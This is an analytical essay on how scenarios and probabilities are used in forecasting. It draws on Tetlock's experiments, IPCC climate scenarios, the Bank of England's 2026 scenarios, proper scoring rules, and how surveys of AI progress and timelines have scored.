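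In one exercise, experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic possibilities added up to 100%. They then gave a probability for each of several branching futures that combined election results, referendums, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, these probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the experts Tetlock calls foxes. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) quotes his explanation that the scenarios' vivid images and plausible plots make it hard for people to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

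LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the effect was larger for experts on the topic than for other professionals, and larger when a scenario described change than when it described more of the same. More detail also strengthened the effect. Knowing the topic did not help, probably because an expert on Canada, for example, can easily think of reasons why each branch might happen.

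Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% leaves the distortion in place. Suppose an expert begins with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert gives 70% to staying together and a total of 88% to various kinds of break-up. Dividing both by 158% gives 44% and 56%, so a break-up is now more likely than not. The 158% is Tetlock's average, but the split is invented. When Tetlock's experts had to make their answers consistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given during the exercise. Collins reports that this shift reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

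The inconsistent totals are better evidence than the loss of accuracy. A total of 158% is wrong whatever happens to Canada, but the accuracy result depends on what happened in just two countries, however many experts took part. Accuracy fell because the exercises raised the probabilities of events that then didn't occur. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if a few more had voted yes, the same exercise might have seemed to improve the forecasts. LeCompte also describes the evidence that scenarios harm accuracy as limited.

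### Overconfidence and hindsight

Companies often use scenarios to counter overconfidence, and some experiments suggest that this can work. Paul Schoemaker found that thinking through scenarios led people to widen ranges that had been too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. However, wider ranges and more consistent choices aren't necessarily more accurate.

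These results are compatible with Tetlock's. Scenarios tend to make people assign less probability to the outcome they already expect and more to outcomes they have just imagined. That helps people whose ranges were too narrow but harms those whose ranges were about right. The hedgehogs in Tetlock's exercises were more overconfident and had more to gain, but they changed their minds least.

Whether a detailed scenario improves a forecast also depends on whether forecasters were already overestimating or underestimating change. Tetlock's experts already gave change too high a probability, according to LeCompte, so vivid stories about change increased their error. AI forecasters have recently made the opposite error. For example, both superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress. A scenario that made fast progress easier to imagine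 might have improved their forecasts, though the tournament didn't test this.

Scenarios about the past can reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's forecasts as better than they were. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts remembered a forecast more accurately, though still imperfectly, after thinking through the conditions that existed when they made it. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to much more than 100%, and foxes again did worst.

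Training may make scenarios safer to use. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the US intelligence agency's forecasting tournaments, spent less than an hour a year teaching some forecasters probabilistic reasoning and others scenario development. The scenario course covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, the rule that the Canada experts broke. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. He is describing the whole programme, so this doesn't show that scenarios caused the improvement, but it suggests that people can learn to use them without losing accuracy.

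### The argument over AI scenarios

In January 2025, people who write about the future of AI argued online about whether detailed scenarios are a good idea. A sceptic described the future as a "cloud of uncertainty" that becomes harder to map further ahead, and argued that a detailed scenario would suggest confidence in one particular model of what will happen. Defenders answered that they were just as uncertain, but that people think better about a specific story, and that writing one can reveal that a forecaster has missed something important or assumed something implausible.

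The experiments support part of the sceptic's case by showing that detail can make events seem more likely, but they didn't measure how confident readers thought the writer was. The newspapers that mistook the year in *AI 2027* for the forecasters' central estimate are more direct evidence, but only one example.

The defenders are right that a specific list can bring up neglected possibilities, as it seems to have done for the Stanford physicians. But the heart-attack experiment shows that people also assign higher probabilities when a description adds nothing new. Forecasters who raise an estimate after writing a scenario can check which happened by trying to name a fact or argument they had missed. If they can't, the increase probably comes from having spent so long on one story.

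One defender suggested that the sceptic also describe a concrete future, so that they could find out where they disagreed. Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to doctors supports this. They recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, and think that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. If one side describes an AI takeover month by month and the other offers only a vague range of possibilities, readers face a choice like that between a detailed diagnosis and "none of the above", an option the Stanford physicians gave too little weight. A few equally detailed accounts of AI progress stalling, or of societies adapting to it, would make the comparison fairer.

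## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Readers who are given several futures in equal detail still have to judge how likely each one is. Scenario builders could assign probabilities, but many refuse on principle. Climate researchers and central bankers have argued for years about whether they should, and both groups have seen how readers respond to scenarios without probabilities.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

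In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. In the six illustrative scenarios, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2100 ranged from below their 2000 level to more than four times that level. The team behind the scenarios, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, gave none of them a probability and recommended none over the others. A year later the IPCC combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

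Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected to scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers would want to know whether warming of 5.8°C was a remote possibility or fairly likely, and that they would make up their own probabilities if the scenario team didn't provide any. Many would assume that every outcome was equally likely, which is also a judgment about probability.

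Suppose that three levels of emissions would cause 2, 3 or 4°C of warming if the climate responds as expected, but that it may respond 0.7, 1 or 1.4 times as strongly. The nine combinations run from 1.4 to 5.6°C. The chance of more than 3.5°C is 33% if all nine are treated as equally likely, because three of them exceed it, but 50% if every temperature in the range is treated as equally likely. Schneider preferred the scenario team's own estimates, however subjective, to those of interest groups free to pick whichever scenario suited them.

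Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The social and economic history of the next century, however, will happen only once and depends on what people choose to do. They worried that expressing expert guesses as probabilities would hide the uncertainty.

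The argument about frequencies is too broad, since it would also rule out probabilities for elections and wars, which forecasters estimate with some success. The argument about choice is stronger, but its strength depends on who uses the scenarios. The world's governments together largely decide future emissions, so for them a probability would be a forecast of their own behaviour. A coastal city deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, and it needs to know how likely the high-emissions scenarios are.

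Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. That summer Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability distribution for warming that treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely. Its 90% range was 1.7 to 4.9°C.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Around 2010, climate researchers adopted four new pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Many studies of climate impacts later described it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new.

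RCP8.5 was convenient for research because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. But calling it "business as usual" suggested a baseline, and readers took it as one. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 came from near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios available when researchers chose it. It would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and lead to about 5°C of warming, while they expected about 3°C under the policies of the time. They labelled the newest version of the pathway "highly unlikely".

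Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the RCP8.5 emissions pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). Total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and they thought it was also the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway and likely to fall further below it. Both sides could be right about the period they cared about most, because a pathway can be a reasonable guide to 2050 but a poor one to 2100. A single probability for the whole pathway would have hidden that part of the disagreement.

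The probabilities that researchers have calculated also disagree. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus (2018) asked experts about long-run economic growth and used the answers in a climate-economy model. They found a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. In 2017 Adrian Raftery and colleagues projected population, income and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output) from past data. Their median for warming by 2100 was 3.2°C, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9°C. Such results depend heavily on whether the forecaster assumes that climate policy and cheaper clean energy will change past trends. This partly supports Grübler and Nakicenovic, because the probabilities are only as good as these assumptions. But readers can see and criticise the assumptions behind a published 35%, which they couldn't do with the words "business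 as usual".

Some users of scenarios need probabilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency needed a weighted average over many futures to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide as a single dollar figure. In 2023 it used probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute, which had surveyed experts on growth and emissions. The IPCC still gives no numerical probabilities for its emissions scenarios, although in 2021 it described the likelihood of the highest ones as low.

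### Bernanke's advice to the Bank of England

Central banks already published probabilities when they took up this question. The Bank of England showed them in a fan chart around its central forecast. After high inflation took the Bank by surprise, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) advised the Bank to drop the fan charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast and publish alternative scenarios beside it.

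One reason was that the central forecast was not always what the Bank expected. The Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would do only what it had announced. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers idled by the pandemic, would end on schedule. Most people expected an extension. In August 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession on the assumption that the government would not help households with their energy bills, though hardly anyone believed the government would do nothing.

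Bernanke also thought the fan charts conveyed "a false sense of precision". He thought it was defensible to start from past forecast errors, but the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee adjusted the width and tilt with little or no analysis. They adjusted the inflation chart without working out what this implied for unemployment or growth. The press and public mostly ignored the charts. Bernanke wanted to drop the fan charts and the mean forecasts the Bank calculated from them, and to describe the balance of risks in words.

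He argued that scenarios would show the public how the Bank might respond if events took a different course, and what would follow if one of its assumptions about the economy was wrong. He didn't ask the Bank to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of his recommendations, but left open whether scenarios could replace the fan charts.

Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely. Barwell argued that interest rates should depend on the average over all possible futures, and that scenarios "cannot help you locate the mean". Under Bernanke's plan, readers would learn that the risks were skewed towards higher inflation, but not by how much. Aikman noted that forecasters could check over many years whether inflation fell within the fan chart's bands as often as it should, but he saw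 no clear way to test scenarios like this.

Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, thought the choice of scenarios would be "even more ad hoc than the fan chart" because there are so many possible ones. He also expected readers to look only at the middle one. He had considered publishing an even number of scenarios with no central forecast, but predicted "a howl of rage" that would make this politically impossible. Kate Barker, another former member, saw one advantage in scenarios, which is that they can separate different uncertainties, such as the outcome of an election and the effects of a shock that has already happened, while a fan chart combines them.

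### Three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank of England adopted the scenario approach in 2025, but it still published a central forecast in February 2026, in which inflation fell to the 2% target. Then a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. In April, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained three scenarios and no central forecast. The scenarios differed in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which are further rises in wages and prices as workers and firms react to the initial shock. The oil prices in the table come from Morningstar's *Outlook for BoE rates uncertain after "active" hold*.

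| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow market futures | Similar peak, then higher for longer | Much higher for a long time |
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | Over 6% |
| Inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

The Bank gave no probabilities, so readers who wanted an average had to supply their own, which is the problem Barwell had described. If C's peak is taken as 6%, weighting the three scenarios equally gives an average inflation peak of 4.4%. Giving C a 20% chance and splitting the rest equally between A and B lowers the average to 4.1%, and giving C a 5% chance lowers it to 3.8%.

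The committee members gave their own weights in words. In the minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026), Governor Andrew Bailey put most weight on scenario B and some on C. Dave Ramsden put equal weight on A and B without completely ruling out C. Swati Dhingra thought all three were still possible, while Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios contained. The public learned more about disagreement within the committee from these statements than it would have from one agreed forecast. But "most weight" could mean 45% or 80%, and an outsider can't average nine such statements.

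One member, Alan Taylor, thought the central forecast still mattered. He argued in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that every scenario departs from some central case, so that case exists whether or not the Bank prints it. He showed that the usual method would have produced a path between A and B in April. He also pointed out that the three scenarios changed both energy prices and second-round effects. With three settings for each, there were nine possible combinations, but the Bank had published only the three in which both rose together, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference between scenarios came from each. In his charts of all nine, energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, and second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third.

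The missing forecast did not provoke Goodhart's howl of rage. Taylor describes the reaction as mostly positive, and in Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former committee members said the approach suited such uncertain times. These are mostly insiders' opinions, and they don't show whether households or firms understood the risks any better.

Half a year later, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November again gave a single expected path, with inflation reaching about 5% by the middle of 2027, between the peaks in scenarios B and C. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, put the figure in its headline, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. Energy prices had risen much further, but the Bank still saw few signs of second-round effects. None of the scenarios published in April combined these two outcomes, though second-round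 effects may not have had time to appear.

### Ways of giving partial weights

Scenario builders can give rough probability bands rather than exact figures or none at all. The IPCC does this for many of its findings, using "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66%. Bailey could have given Scenario B a band of 50–70%. If the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, the low ends of the bands must add up to no more than 100% and the high ends to at least 100%.

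A probability band is precise enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. In the earlier example, the precaution was worth buying if the chance of a loss was above 10%. A band of 15–30% would justify buying it, but a band of 5–20% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the planner would need a better estimate or a cheaper precaution.

Another approach is to give probabilities only for things outside the user's control. The IPCC does this when it gives a range of warming for each emissions scenario without saying how likely the scenario is. It estimates how the climate will respond and leaves decisions about emissions to governments. The Bank sets interest rates but does not control energy prices. Taylor reports that Bank staff set energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options markets.

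That figure means that markets implied about a 5% chance of energy prices at least as high as Scenario C's, not a 5% chance of the whole scenario. The chance of prices closer to C's than to B's would be larger, since that range starts halfway between them. C also assumes strong second-round effects, which oil and gas options don't measure. And option prices include what investors will pay for protection against a price shock, so they are only a rough guide to its probability.

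This approach answers Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection about choice, but different users need different probabilities. The head of a leading AI company can influence how fast AI advances and how securely the company stores its models. A school system planning its curriculum can influence neither, so it needs probabilities for both. Sometimes other people's choices depend on the user's. If the United States restricted its own AI companies, China might become more or less willing to do the same, so American officials would need a separate probability of Chinese cooperation for each policy they were considering.

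A third option is to publish a baseline beside a few weighted alternatives. Michael Grady, an economist at Aviva Investors, proposed in Aikman and Barwell's collection that Bank staff prepare a benchmark forecast and several alternatives, and tell the committee how likely they think each one is. Taylor wants to keep the central forecast and suggests adding guidance on probabilities to the scenarios. This approach gives Barwell most of what he needs to estimate the mean, and it also shows the scenarios behind it. Many readers will still quote only the baseline, as the Resolution Foundation's headline suggests, but that number would at least reflect the forecasters' view of all the scenarios, unlike RCP8.5.

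### What AI scenario builders do

Neither the British government's five AI scenarios nor the three economic cases by Korinek and colleagues include probabilities or a baseline forecast. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its five scenarios, which partly separates what the user controls from everything else. A department could therefore assign probabilities to all five without predicting its own decisions, but it would have to get those probabilities from another source.

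Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a rough probability of 5% to 20%. They also publish probability distributions for when AI will reach various milestones, but these don't give the probability of the other events in a scenario. The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to a baseline with weighted alternatives, because it includes an unconditional forecast and a probability for each scenario.

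In the survey, the researchers wrote the scenarios and other people judged how likely they were, two jobs that most scenario teams combine or leave half done. Separating them is particularly useful when the people writing the scenarios also want a certain future to happen, as Kokotajlo's team does with Plan A. A survey also partly addresses the worry about false expert agreement, since it can show how much individual answers differ. The Bank's minutes did something similar without numbers.

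Users of AI scenarios will probably assign their own probabilities to them, as users of climate scenarios did, but it is hard to predict which scenario they will favour. Goodhart expected people to choose the middle one, while many climate researchers chose the highest. An explicit warning may not stop users from assigning probabilities, since users of climate scenarios did so even though the IPCC team and the researchers who developed the RCPs had made clear that they were not making forecasts.

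AI forecasters have less to base probabilities on than forecasters in either of the older fields. Climate scientists may disagree about future emissions, but they can use well-tested physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. Economists have no comparable model of how AI's abilities affect growth or unemployment. The Bank can look up what investors will pay for protection against expensive oil, but no market of similar size prices rapid AI progress. Probabilities for AI scenarios will therefore rest mostly on judgement, which is a reason to give them as ranges and name the people who chose them.

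Probabilities will also go out of date quickly. Researchers were still calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" almost a decade after its publication, although clean energy had become far cheaper by then. AI can change that much in a year. A scenario may remain a useful description of what could happen long after its original probability is wrong, so it makes sense to publish the probabilities separately, with a date, and revise them without rewriting the scenarios. The Bank already revises its outlook four times a year.

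## How baseline forecasts are scored

A forecaster who publishes a dated baseline can later compare it with what happened. If the forecast is a single number, its distance from the outcome is a fair score. A probability or a range needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that calculates a score from the forecast and the outcome. Under all the rules below, a lower score is better.

### Three proper scoring rules

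A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70%, but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so forecasters can score better under this rule by exaggerating.

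The Brier score fixes this by squaring the gap. For a stated probability p and an outcome o:

B = (p − o)²

If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to what happened:

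L = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For a yes-or-no question, the expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the lowest point is again at p = q. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which can't exceed 1. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. For a quantity such as growth, the logarithmic score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value.

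The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to a result of x or less, and y is the actual result:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

The term 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 when y is at most x, and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every x. Honest reporting gives the best expected score on each question, so it also gives the best expected total. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

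Suppose two forecasters each predict next year's best AI score on some benchmark with a bell curve centered on 60%. One curve has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the other has 10.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 56% to 64% | 47% to 73% |
| **If the result is 70%** | | |
| Brier score for "will it be above 65%?" | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic score | 7.6 | 3.7 |
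| CRPS | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| **If the result is 62%** | | |
| Brier score for "will it be above 65%?" | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| CRPS | 1.2 | 2.5 |

A result of 70% is outside the narrow range but inside the wide one, and the wide forecast scores better under every rule. At 62%, the result is inside both ranges, and the narrow forecast scores better because it put more probability near the result. Under the logarithmic score and the CRPS, the two forecasts score equally when the result is about 5 points from 60%, so the narrow forecast would still score better at 64.5%, which is just outside its 80% range.

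### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness, so they favour the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

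A forecaster's 80% ranges are tested by their hit rate, the share that contain the outcome. Even a calibrated forecaster will rarely get exactly 80%, and with n independent ranges the standard deviation of the hit rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 10 ranges, a calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of six or fewer hits. With 60, the hit rate will be between 70% and 90% about 95% of the time. A hit rate of 70% therefore starts to suggest miscalibration only when there are about 60 independent outcomes.

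It also helps to check whether the misses fall above or below the range. If the range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, about a tenth of outcomes should land below it and a tenth above. A forecaster whose misses all land above the range is underestimating, even if the range catches exactly 80% of outcomes. A forecaster could also reach 80% without knowing anything about the subject, by giving extremely wide ranges for eight of ten questions and extremely narrow ones for the other two.

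### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best public record for short-range AI forecasts comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey's questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

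The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

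The table gives the median forecast for each quantity. Some respondents also gave 80% ranges, and the last column shows how many of those contained the result.

| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
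| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

Forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 13 and 20 points too low on OSWorld and Cybench. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. (The revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may be out of date.)

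Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would give $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from respondents underestimating growth, which was a factor of about 4.8. As Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge, the survey also gave the best Cybench score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking ability.

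The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, twelve times the previous record. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups produced a median that was almost exactly right.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's analysis resolved all three as yes. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the ruling on the weapons question is debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues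 had expected that question to have no valid answer, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without it, the average is 0.14, which is clearly better than guessing.

Across all seven quantities, 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. That is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, but the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes. If revenue grows faster than expected, it falls outside hundreds of people's ranges at once, so the 77% could easily have been much higher or lower in another year.

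Ajeya Cotra, who came third, misjudged revenue, as everyone else did. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had forecast $17 billion. She was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026. Nobody can grade that round until the year ends, but some other forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by December. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

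In January, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance each of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. If she was well calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her count as of August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. The only harder task it might have done was writing a publishable mathematics paper. It had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough.

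Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Counting results early favours that conclusion, because a task completed by August already counts as a success, but an unfinished task can't be counted as a failure until December. She also acknowledges that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress over a longer period of 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Digest survey mostly attracted people who already expected fast progress, so its results conflict with these less than they first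 seem to.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored against an outcome yet, but researchers can check how stable they are. A forecast should change when there is news. If it changes by much more than the news seems to justify, or if rewording the question produces a very different answer, its central date deserves less trust.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports surveys of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could perform every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance.

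| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task had barely moved in the six years before the 13-year jump. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so researchers had new information. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those from the original two. The jump is hard to interpret because the same researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved earlier by an average of only one year. The date by which they gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do every task moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027.

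The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts more than the year's news did. Researchers who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance answered, on average, 17 years from 2023, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed future years implied 34 years. How the answers are combined also has a large effect, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Larger samples can't fix either problem. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 the year before, which narrowed the confidence interval around researchers' average opinion, but the researchers disagreed with one another as much as before.

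A steady average can also hide a large change in respondents' forecasts. In a separate 2019 survey, new respondents gave a median of 2060, almost the same as in 2016. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Later surveys have not settled on a date. AI Impacts, which runs the conference surveys, ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In the spring 2026 panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s. The panel's definition covered only non-physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as a person,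 so it was easier to meet than the one in the conference surveys. The later date probably reflects different people and a different question, and it isn't good evidence that experts have become more cautious. Lifland and colleagues, in contrast, had brought their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027 by November 2026, though in August even the one who expected it soonest had given it only even odds before 2029.

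### What a good score can't show

Like the four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the survey's five benchmark results provide less evidence than their number suggests. Epoch AI points out that scores on the five benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying ability. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as this many independent ones:

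n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6, which is an invented figure, that comes to about 1.5.

Benchmarks also become less useful for scoring forecasts as results approach the highest possible score. About 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are probably faulty, so a forecast near 90% was already close to that limit. Near the limit, forecasters who expect steady progress and those who expect explosive progress will give almost the same number, so the result can't distinguish between their views. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that some now do so in months. If a test is replaced or revised, the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. For example, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through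 the period that respondents were forecasting.

Accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over the long run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 is on track. This inference is weak because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmark questions. Their scores were slightly better, but the difference was well within chance.

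Even a disagreement about the benchmark trend itself takes years to show. If one forecaster thinks time horizons double every six months and another thinks every seven, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.2 after one year and 2.7 after five. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty in measuring a single model's time horizon, since the 95% interval Cotra reported for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.

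## How conditional and rare-event forecasts are scored

People who forecast 2025 benchmark results could check their accuracy at the end of that year. People who forecast what would follow from an unlikely event seldom can, because the event usually doesn't happen. Forecasts of whether the unlikely event will happen can be checked, but the answer is nearly always "no", which both good and bad forecasters will have expected.

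### Conditions that never come true

A grader can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs, and otherwise has to cancel it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Only one of those three forecasts will be scored, and the economists estimate a 14% chance that it will be the one for rapid progress.

Honest forecasts still minimize the expected penalty when questions are cancelled this way, because cancelling only multiplies that penalty by c, the probability of the condition. But a small c also reduces the expected penalty for carelessness. Under the Brier score, a probability that is 20 points off adds an average of 0.04 to the penalty if the condition is certain, 0.0056 if it has a 14% chance, and 0.0004 if it has a 1% chance. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to take care over the least likely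 scenarios, and a good record on conditional questions comes mostly from those with likelier conditions.

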